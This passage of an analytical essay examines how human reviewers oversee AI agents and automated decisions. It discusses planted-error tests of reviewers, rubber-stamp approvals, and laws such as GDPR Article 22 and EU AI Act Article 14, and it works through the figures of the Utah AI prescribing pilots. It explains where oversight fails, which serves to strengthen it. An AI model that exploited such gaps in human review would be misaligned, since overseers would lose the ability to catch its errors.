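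The rise from 20 to 30 depends on the assumed burden of effort. In Lijo's model from the first section, a better machine leaves the share of errors getting through unchanged as long as a well-informed reviewer finds checking worthwhile. In both models, the detection rate still falls as the machine improves.

Planted errors can restore some of the reviewer's incentive to look for errors. If an organisation adds 50 to the 1,000 actions in the last row, 60 of the 1,050 items are wrong. If the reviewer can't tell planted errors from real ones and gains as much from catching either, they catch about 46% of each, and about five real errors get through instead of nine. If the reviewer learns to recognise the planted errors, this improvement disappears, but their scores on planted errors look excellent.

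Lack of effort is probably only part of the reason screeners miss rare threats. The title of *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* suggests that motivation matters. But Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved their overall detection without reducing the extra misses caused by rarity. A bonus for every error caught might therefore make reviewers better in general but still worse at catching rare errors than common ones.

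### Planted errors for people who approve AI agents

Two papers from 2026 propose similar tests for people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. An employer could give an overseer who misses them a break, different work or more training.

A single miss is weak evidence for any of these. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors has an 89% chance of missing at least one out of ten. A short break takes little time, so it could reasonably follow one miss, but compulsory retraining should wait for the results of a few dozen tests.

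Mitchell and colleagues also warn that monitoring overseers' behaviour is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to judge performance, and that people may start working to raise their scores. Airports already attach rewards and penalties to screeners' scores. An employer who mainly wants to know whether approvals are informative could avoid much of this by pooling results across a team.

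*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would use the tests as part of the evidence for whether a bank's agent really operates under human control. It describes five levels of autonomy, including one at which a person approves every material action. If the records show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as operating at the next level up, where it handles whole tasks and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.

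The evidence would include how long approvals take and how often people edit or reject proposals. It would also include "habituation testing", in which the system occasionally proposes an action that is materially wrong but harmless, records whether the reviewer notices, and blocks the action before it takes effect. This testing could distinguish the careful reviewer in the first section from the random one, who had almost the same approval rate.

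Using only harmless errors could weaken the test. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, people got better at finding what the tests contained, so a reviewer who practises on harmless errors may get better mainly at catching those. Because the system intercepts test proposals, it could show a dangerous one, such as a payment to the wrong account, without risking any money. Measuring how often reviewers object wrongly would also require proposals known to be sound.

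No organisation appears to have planted errors in the routine work of people who approve AI agents' actions and published the detection rates. Anthropic gave planted commands to testers hired for a one-off study, and the medical trials used simulated cases.

The number of tests required shouldn't be an obstacle. If a company has 20 reviewers who each answer 50 requests a day, and 3% of those requests are tests, it collects 30 results daily. That is enough to tell whether the team catches closer to 50% or 80% of the planted errors. Getting 28 results for each reviewer would take about four working weeks.

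## Laws that require meaningful human review

European rules require extra training for airport screeners who find too few of the fake threats inserted into their scans. Laws on human review of automated decisions rarely require a similar measurement of how many errors reviewers catch. Some require only that a person take part, while others require that the person be able to object, which takes authority, information and time. An official can meet both requirements without ever noticing a mistake, so meeting them doesn't show that the review catches errors.

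### Decisions made "solely" by a computer

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. Read literally, it stops applying once a person clicks "approve". In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) points out that this gives organisations a reason to add a superficial human check.

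European data protection authorities said in joint guidance that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and Britain's ICO said that rubber-stamping an automated decision doesn't exempt it from Article 22. None of the policies Green read defines "meaningful" involvement precisely, but he finds three common elements. Reviewers must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the system's output. These conditions make it possible for reviewers to object, but don't require anyone to check whether they object to the right decisions.

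In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on another way around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a company can't avoid the rule just by passing its score to someone else who formally decides.

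The SCHUFA test covers how much a score influences a decision but not whether anyone corrects the score's mistakes. A bank that overrode a fifth of its scores at random would look fairly independent of them, but its review wouldn't make loan decisions more accurate.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows more solely automated decisions, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention.

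Human review then often happens only if someone asks for it. Green objects that a right to request review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it. The few requests that are made also provide little information about the overall error rate, as with insurance appeals.

The ICO's advice to log overrides and test reviewers with misleading information is closer to a request for evidence, but it is only good practice, and the Act does not set a detection rate that reviewers must meet.

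### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit, policing and courts. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply its system in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
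- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

The article mostly lists in detail what a person needs in order to object. It also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and that oversight aim to prevent or minimise risks. A strict regulator could read that as a demand for results, but the article gives no way to measure them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) calls it a challenge to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise their own automation bias.

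Awareness of automation bias is probably the weakest item on the list. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course, and wrong recommendations still lowered their scores.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, Article 14 also forbids anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each person catches 60% of false matches and their errors are independent, together they catch 84%, but if the same lookalikes fool both, they still catch only 60%. Requiring separate verification prevents one person from copying the other, but both may still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred picture.

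The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

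The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. Those standards could still require providers to test whether trained overseers catch planted errors. The law also weakened a duty relevant to reviewers' training. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, but only to take measures that help staff develop that understanding.

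### Insurance denials in California and Arizona

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may make that decision, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually. The director must use independent judgement and can't rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

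A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 such denials with one click, which would be hard to reconcile with either law. An insurer might still argue that denying a claim over mismatched billing codes isn't a judgement about medical necessity.

Both laws require a person with the power to object, but neither requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials that person stops. California also requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically. Those reviews could reduce the number of wrong recommendations, but they wouldn't show how many the doctors catch.

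Michigan's law after MiDAS went further by banning the use of averaged wages. A ban on a known bad input works even if the reviewer is inattentive.

### A regulator's list of mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor sets a higher standard in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), which calls oversight "effective" only if the oversight has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Showing that oversight meets this standard would require evidence about results. But the paper says that it offers no legal interpretation, so its definition isn't binding.

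Much of the paper describes assumptions that lead organisations to expect too much from reviewers. One is that a system will refer unusual cases to a person. But the system may not detect that a case is unusual, or it may register uncertainty and have no way to pass the case on. For example, if a benefits system is supposed to refer conflicting income records to an official, this safeguard fails when the system doesn't detect the conflict.

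Another assumption is that reviewers have the authority to change the result. In 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

The EDPS also argues that a decision can be automated even if a person supervises it. It recommends presuming that a decision is automated wherever people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers frequently followed the tool's predictions. They may simply have agreed with accurate predictions, but the presumption is still a sensible precaution because it requires the organisation to show that its reviewers contribute something.

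### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and court or agency policies on government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

His first objection is that people can't do what the rules require. Most of the research he reviews finds that people defer to wrong advice, reject good advice and usually make decisions worse when they override algorithms. If so, giving reviewers more discretion can add errors, and a right to human intervention only gives another person the same difficult task.

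Rules requiring human review also make poor systems look acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin both allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept their discretion, though Wisconsin's court acknowledged that the tool was imperfect. Neither court relied on evidence that judges could tell which scores were wrong. If a bad score then leads to an unjust sentence, the vendor can blame the judge, who had the final say.

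Green's first objection is too sweeping. The second readers in Strasbourg corrected almost half of the wrong mammogram readings, and Green himself cites evidence that Allegheny County's hotline staff overrode many errors. But the county cited its workers' discretion as a safeguard before that evidence appeared. Legislators who require review likewise can't tell in advance whether they will get reviewers like Allegheny's or doctors who click through a batch.

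Green would therefore require agencies to justify an algorithm in a written report before using it. The report would have to explain why the algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. An agency couldn't use the algorithm without this evidence, or until the public had reviewed and approved the report.

This would have stopped Michigan from treating a finding as sound merely because an employee had handled it. It could also block an algorithm that is more accurate than the officials it advises because their review adds nothing. In that case, it would be better to judge the algorithm on its own accuracy and stop presenting the review as a safeguard. The agency would have to repeat the test after launch, since detection rates change.

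### Reasons for review other than catching errors

Human review can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes the result. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their explanation. Green acknowledges this, citing evidence that people find evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising and an argument that individual justice requires human judgement. A reviewer can also give reasons that the person affected can contest, and can be held responsible for the decision.

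None of this depends on the detection rate. Holding a court hearing shows respect for the defendant even if the judge would have reached the same verdict from the case file alone.

I think this reply defends human review, but not most approvals. Dignity requires someone to consider the person's circumstances, and a reviewer who signs after 1.2 seconds hasn't done that. To contest a decision, people need to know the reasons and reach someone who can change it. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if they had a real chance to prevent the mistake. Otherwise they are there to absorb the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

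Respect for people's dignity may justify requiring human review, but it is no reason to count the review as a safety measure. A legislature can guarantee a hearing for the sake of dignity and separately require proof that the system is accurate enough. It is a problem when an agency offers the hearing as that proof.

### A hundred acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah has tied the amount of human review to measured results. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an app prescribes acne treatments to adults. The app examines the patient's medical history and a scan of their face, then chooses among eight topical medicines, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and other parties, including Nolla, runs for 12 months,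 says the state isn't endorsing the technology, and forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service.

Physicians' involvement decreases in three stages, according to the company's account in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026). For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

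To reach the next stage, the app needs the state's written approval, must agree with the physicians at least 95% of the time, and must cause no serious adverse events. It must also miss no "hard stops", which are cases it should refer to a physician at once because the patient doesn't qualify for the drug (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026).

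Suppose the physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions. Even if they would have caught every error, the app's true error rate *e* could be as high as about 3%, the usual upper limit at 95% confidence. At that rate, the chance of 100 sound prescriptions in a row is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

If the physicians catch only a share *d* of the errors, the chance that a prescription is wrong and somebody notices is *e* × *d*. The clean record limits that product to 3%, so the limit on *e* itself is 3% divided by *d*:

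| Share of errors the physicians catch | Upper limit on the error rate after 100 clean reviews | After 500 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 33% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Unknown | No limit | No limit |

The 33% row matches the catch rate of the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted patient messages and missed about two thirds of the planted errors. If Nolla's two physicians each caught a third of errors independently, together they would catch 56%, and the limit after 100 prescriptions would be 5.3%. But they review the same patient information and proposed treatment, so they may well miss the same errors.

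A record with no objections would be odd. Nolla says its app agreed with doctors in more than 96% of cases in internal tests, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. If physicians object to 4% of prescriptions, the chance of no objections in 100 is only 1.7%. If that happens, the state should ask whether the physicians are still looking closely.

A worse problem with the 95% target is that careless reviewers make it easier to meet. If 15 of the first 100 prescriptions were wrong, physicians who caught all 15 and objected to nothing else would agree with the app 85% of the time, and the pilot couldn't advance. Physicians who caught only five would agree with it 95% of the time, so the app would meet the target even though ten wrong prescriptions went out.

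The ban on missed hard stops doesn't fully solve this, because someone has to notice that the app missed one. Serious adverse events are better evidence, since they can come to light without the reviewer. But Nolla chose acne partly because the treatments are low-risk, so a wrong cream will usually do no serious harm. The low risk is a good reason to allow the pilot, but it also makes the absence of serious harm weak evidence that the app chooses well.

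In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser called the first 100 patients "critically important", in addition to more than 10,000 cases tested beforehand. If the 96% agreement comes from those earlier cases, up to about 400 disagreements may be on file. Independent dermatologists could judge who was right in each disagreement and check a random sample of the agreements. That would reveal more about the app's errors than another 100 approvals.

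### Results from Utah's earlier pilot

Utah's first AI prescribing pilot, run by Doctronic, renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for its suspension. Officials refused, saying a physician reviewed every decision and the pilot was therefore already operating "safely at the standard of care", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). That conclusion holds only if physicians check the AI's renewals about as well as they would handle their own.

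TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. It is somewhat reassuring that the physicians didn't approve everything, but the results don't show how many bad renewals they missed.

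The Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), provides for scoring disagreements by risk. This helps separate trivial objections from dangerous errors, but an error that the physician approved doesn't count as a disagreement, so it gets no score.

Other Utah pilots have stricter targets. One that addresses a shortage of mental health providers requires more than 98% agreement in the first 250 cases and more than 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would miss these targets and Nolla's. If reviewers are careful, the AI has to perform better to meet a higher target, but reviewers may also be more tempted to approve a doubtful case so that the pilot can advance.

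Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) criticises staged pilots because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". For acne cream, occasional review could be enough if it reliably detected when prescribing got worse. Suppose Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong. A random 10% sample would contain about one of the ten wrong prescriptions, and a physician who catches a third of the errors in it would find at least one in only about 28% of months.

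Utah could test its reviewers with planted errors. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions, and the state is setting up a network of outside evaluators. Either the physician or the evaluators could add 28 invented patients to the first stage, each with a prescription that their medical history rules out. That would be enough to tell whether the reviewing physicians catch closer to 50% or 80% of such errors, without giving any real patient the wrong drug.
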